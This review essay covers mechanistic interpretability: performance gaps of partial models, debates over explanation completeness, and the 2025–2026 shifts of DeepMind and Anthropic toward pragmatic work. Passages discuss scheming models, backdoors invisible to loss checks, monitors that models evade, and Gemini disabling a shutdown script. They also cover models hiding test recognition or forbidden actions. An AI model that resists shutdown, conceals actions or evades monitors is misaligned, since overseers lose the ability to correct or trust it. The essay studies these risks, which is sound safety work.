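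In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind give their impression that a network has some legible structure that drives its main behaviours, plus a long tail of increasingly messy heuristics that also affect performance. Researchers have had most of their successes with the legible structure and have made little progress on the tail. One piece of evidence is that larger sparse autoencoders pick up concepts that smaller ones left in the error, which suggests that the error isn't just interference from superposition.

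If missing rare facts cause most of a gap, its size should vary a lot between tokens. The partial model would match the full one on ordinary grammar and do much worse on surnames, dates and quotations. Adding parts would narrow the gap slowly, and each new part would do a small, recognisable job. If the partial model instead lacked a general ability such as induction, its loss would rise wherever a text repeats itself, and adding one mechanism would remove much of that increase.

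Errors can also build up across layers, as in Anthropic's replacement models. Researchers can check for this by replacing layers one at a time and then all together. If 20 replacements raise the loss by 0.01 nats each when made alone and by 0.2 nats in total when made together, the errors simply add up. If the total is 1.5 nats, most of the gap comes from how the errors interact. Researchers can also give each substitute the inputs it would receive in the full model. When Braun and colleagues did this with one set of transcoders, the gap fell to less than a tenth of its previous size.

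A third check is to adjust the partial model slightly without adding any parts. Yan and colleagues recovered almost half a nat this way with their sparse version of GPT-2, so much of their original gap didn't come from missing connections. The adjustment has to be small, though, because longer retraining could teach the partial model things its original parts never contained.

Researchers disagree about how often the test itself causes the gap. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023) is a written debate between Neel Nanda and two sceptics, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris. Nanda suggested that some of the lost performance comes from clumsy ablation, a problem that Li and Janson later measured. The reply was that the explanation might be wrong in some important way. Nanda agreed that it would be very bad if the unexplained half contained a different algorithm.

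The parts may also be poorly chosen. A mechanism can be simple when described with one set of parts and extremely complicated with another, as Arora and colleagues found when they compared neurons with MLP outputs. The best test is to compare the gaps left by different kinds of parts in partial models of equal size. If one kind does far better, the others probably made structure harder to see. If very different kinds all leave about the same gap, the model may really need that many parts.

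These causes can occur together, and a correct explanation can also be too coarse to run. Nanda's main example in the debate was an attention head in GPT-2 small that performs copy suppression, which means it lowers the score of an earlier word that the model is about to repeat. When researchers restricted the head to this behaviour, it kept 77% of its benefit on general text. When they also restricted its query to the directions they thought mattered, the figure fell to 30–40%.

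The researchers then looked through a sample of the cases where the head helped most, and Nanda recalled that nearly all were variants of copy suppression. The missing 60–70% therefore probably reflects details of how the head selects words to suppress that the explanation doesn't capture, rather than a second function. The sceptics weren't satisfied, and said explanations might need to be right to "many nines of reliability" instead of slightly more than half.

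They had a similar objection to labelling neurons that fire on French text as "French". A model has several of these neurons, and they can't all be doing the same thing. Each probably has a more specific function, and much of its value to the model may come from how its activations differ from those the label would predict.

### Several explanations can fit equally well

A small gap rules out many bad explanations, but more than one usually remains. For example, a network that should answer yes when exactly one of two switches is on could check that at least one is on and that they aren't both on. It could also check whether only the first is on or only the second is. Both methods give the right answer in all four cases, so the outputs can't show which one the network uses. A network might even contain the neurons for both.

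Statisticians call an explanation identifiable if the evidence rules out every alternative. Méloux and colleagues (2025) tested whether circuit explanations meet this standard, using networks small enough to list every candidate. The explanations failed because more than one circuit reproduced the same behaviour, a single circuit had more than one valid interpretation, and several different algorithms matched the network's internal states. The team notes that people may not need a unique explanation if they only want to predict and control a network.

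It isn't clear how much worse the problem is in a language model. General text constrains an explanation far more than four combinations of switches do, but a larger network also has far more possible circuits. The results so far aren't reassuring, since both transcoder features and the pieces from parameter decomposition change a good deal between training runs.

The gap is least informative when people already know how to do the task. A pocket calculator would match the output of a network that adds numbers without error, but nobody would learn anything about the network from it. Greenblatt accepts this and thinks such tasks need a test like causal scrubbing. He thinks the gap is much better evidence on ordinary text. Nobody knows how to write a readable program that predicts English nearly as well as a large language model, so anyone who produced one by studying a model must have learned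 a lot from it.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) draws the same distinction more formally. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate values also closely match the model's activations at each layer, over a stated set of inputs. A cross-layer transcoder that skips several steps of the original computation would be less faithful in the second sense, even if its final predictions matched the model's perfectly.

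But an exact copy of the network would pass both tests, and nobody would understand it any better than the original. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore want explanations to compress what they describe in a form that helps people understand it. They point out that a zip file is shorter than the original file but no easier to read. The approach also rests on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise. If the conjecture is false, researchers could keep narrowing the gap without ever being able to understand the result. Some partial models already have this problem, such as the one-layer transformer that Turner and colleagues wrote out as 50 million connections.

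### Plausible explanations of random networks

Some methods will find an explanation whether or not there is anything to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics detected responses to social scenes in a dead fish. Similarly, several common interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders and even some causal tests, can give plausible explanations of neural networks whose weights are random and so don't reflect any training.

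The natural remedy is to run the same method on an untrained network, or on a nonsensical task as Drori did, and report how much better it does on the trained network or the real task. Low loss on general text also gives some protection, since an untrained network can't predict English. But a search through millions of components can still add information of its own, as Chang and Bergen's did in networks with random weights.

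A mathematician who commented on *an ambitious vision for interpretability* asked whether researchers might be able to explain a model on many small regions of its data but have no explanation that covers all of them. A partial model that switched between thousands of such explanations could have a tiny gap, but someone would still have to explain how it switches, and that might be the hardest part. Nguyen's n-gram rules did not explain the switching, since the best rule for each token was known only after the transformer had made its prediction.

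### Is the last 0.1% the part that matters?

A nearly complete explanation of a model may still leave out what matters most for safety. The main worry is scheming, or deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. Greenblatt has argued that a good enough explanation would probably expose this. If researchers could explain 99.9% of a model's loss on its training data in human terms, and confirm the explanation with a method such as causal scrubbing, they would probably understand almost everything interesting the model had learned in training. A scheming model would presumably reason about its plans on a fairly large share of inputs, so it would be hard to reach 99.9% without explaining that reasoning.

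Greenblatt also gave the main objections. The crucial mechanism could be in the remaining 0.1%, or it could have entered the model outside ordinary training, for example as a planted backdoor. A backdoor that responds only to a phrase absent from the test text would not show up even in that 0.1%, because a partial model has exactly the same loss on that text with or without it.

Much therefore depends on which text researchers use. They have mostly run partial language models on web pages, children's stories and code, but the computation that would lead a model to deceive its developers may never occur while it predicts the next word of a web page. Greenblatt's argument is about the model's own training data. For a current AI agent, that data would include long sequences of actions, and nobody has come close to explaining 99.9% of the loss on those. The argument seems fairly strong for reasoning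 a model does all the time, but weak for anything it does rarely.

The 2023 debate addressed a less extreme version of the same question. Greenblatt estimated, with some uncertainty about the numbers, that a partial model of GPT-4 would be no better than GPT-3.5 if it recovered less than about 98% of the loss relative to simple word statistics. An explanation that covered 90% might therefore describe only abilities that a weaker and safer model also has.

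Nanda found this compelling but doubted that researchers needed to explain anything like 99%. He thought most of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 came from a few crucial places where only GPT-4 gets the answer right, rather than from GPT-4 being slightly better at everything. If so, researchers could study those places directly. On a set of interview-level programming problems, for example, GPT-4 solved about 50% and GPT-3.5 about 20%, so a partial model of GPT-4 that solved 40% would have to contain something GPT-3.5 lacks. The objection was that these problems draw on so much of the model that reaching 40% may be as hard as explaining 98% of the loss on web text.

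The sceptics suggested another test that would make a small gap more meaningful. Researchers would work out how a large model does something that a small model can't, then add that explanation to the small model. If this closed 80% of the gap between the two models, the explanation would have to contain knowledge that only the large one had. The test would avoid giving researchers credit for grammar and common phrases. Everyone in the debate expected it to be very hard, partly because factual knowledge is probably spread over many MLP layers.

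*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* also contains a more pessimistic argument that even a complete explanation might not rule out scheming. The explanation could be an enormous program in which every variable and step makes sense, but the steps combine in a way nobody foresaw. Bridges have failed like this even though engineers understood every bolt. On this view, even if the research goes well, evidence from interpretability is unlikely to change the odds of scheming by more than a factor of ten. That would reduce a 10% suspicion to about 1%, which is useful but not a guarantee.

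It should be much easier to show that a model is scheming than to show that it isn't. Researchers who understood only a small part of a model might still be able to use that knowledge to construct a situation in which the model tries to seize power, and one convincing case would be enough. A large performance gap wouldn't matter much for this purpose.

### Google DeepMind gives up on completeness

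Nanda and colleagues came to see this kind of partial understanding as the better goal. In an essay of 1 December 2025, they announced that the Google DeepMind team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They still regard full reverse-engineering as one reasonable bet among several, but near-complete success seemed far out of reach. Backup components make the results of ablation hard to interpret, and features may be spread across layers. Modern models also use tools and produce long chains of reasoning with some randomness at every step, so there is much more to explain than a single prediction. In his introduction to an interview with Nanda, Wiblin reports Nanda's view that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead".

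The team also criticised the performance gap as a measure of progress. They had spent much of 2024 making sparse autoencoders more accurate, but in the end couldn't say what a lower but still nonzero error allowed anyone to do. They learned more from testing predictions about practical tasks. For example, they had expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, and this was mostly false. They now think even the most ambitious work should be judged by results on practical tasks.

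Their best example involves Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that showed no misaligned behaviour in its alignment tests but had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its activations linked to this recognition. When they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers did this with very little understanding of the rest of the model, and years of work on autoencoders hadn't produced anything better for the purpose.

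In another case, the team didn't need to look inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. Once the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied.

These are good arguments for working on practical problems, but they don't show that the gap is useless. Converting the gap to pretraining compute at least partly explains what a nonzero error means, because it shows how capable a model the explanation could replace. It still doesn't show what anyone could do with the explanation, which is what the team most wanted to know.

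Critics of the new approach thought it would make important discoveries less likely. One commenter pointed out that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would be useful, and certainly not within ten years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability researchers have to use resource-intensive methods and then compete with methods that need far fewer resources and never look inside the model, so the work that survives will be whatever wins those comparisons, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. By contrast, another commenter, who had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years, thought researchers in the field should ask why they took so long to change course.

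Nanda and colleagues concede that curiosity-driven research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and say they disagree among themselves about how much of it there should be. They think the field already has plenty, because it is what many researchers enjoy most.

### Gao's case for the ambitious aim

Leo Gao replied four days later in *an ambitious vision for interpretability*, writing for himself and not for OpenAI. He first argues that a good explanation can settle questions that experiments on a model's behaviour leave open, such as whether the model is scheming. He compares those experiments to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time. Someone who switches to a proper debugger often finds that they had been making several wrong assumptions.

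He also expects future systems to be very different from current ones. A safety technique that seems to work for unknown reasons could stop working at any time, and researchers who understand why it works are more likely to foresee its failure. This is probably his strongest point against the Sonnet example, because subtracting a direction worked on that model but nobody knows whether it will work on the next one.

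Unlike the Google DeepMind team, Gao wants to keep measuring gaps, with stricter tests such as causal scrubbing and running a model on predicted activations. The zero scores on the strictest versions don't discourage him, since they leave plenty of room to measure progress. A realistic target might be a fully interpretable model as good as GPT-1, and researchers could learn from it how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

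The commenter who called full understanding unattainable also considered a weaker aim, explanations that are very reliable. But backup heads and heads that work against the right answer had made the commenter less hopeful about that too. If very reliable explanations are all the ambitious researchers want, it's hard to see how their aim differs from the pragmatic one.

A more sympathetic commenter thought the difference would show up once developers rely on the tools. If they use a detector to decide which models to keep, they will also favour models that it misses. A deeper understanding might let them find and fix the cause of the bad behaviour, and might be harder for a model to evade. The commenter agreed that current methods are very limited, but thought they could become more useful with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of work by AI systems.

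### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team has since become more pragmatic too. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team's main aim used to be to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year it has shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but most of Lindsey's reasons for the shift concern how urgently people need interpretability tools.

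A model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This weakens part of the pragmatic case from 2025, because Google DeepMind's team relied on reading Gemini's reasoning to work out why it resisted shutdown. Anthropic also needs to investigate real incidents, including attacks by AI systems on real computers and attempts to hide forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on knowing what the model was representing internally when it acted.

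None of this requires a small performance gap. Anthropic has had more success with tools that translate a model's activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild them from the descriptions. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested but didn't say so.

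A small gap can be misleading with this method too. If the second copy rebuilds an activation accurately, the description must contain the necessary information, but the two copies could be using words in ways a human reader would misunderstand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the training doesn't explicitly reward readable or faithful descriptions. The descriptions still became more informative during training, and other methods supported the audit's main findings. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticises the method because the describer can invent thoughts the model never had, and nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which words. Anthropic already uses tools of this kind in its monitoring, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.
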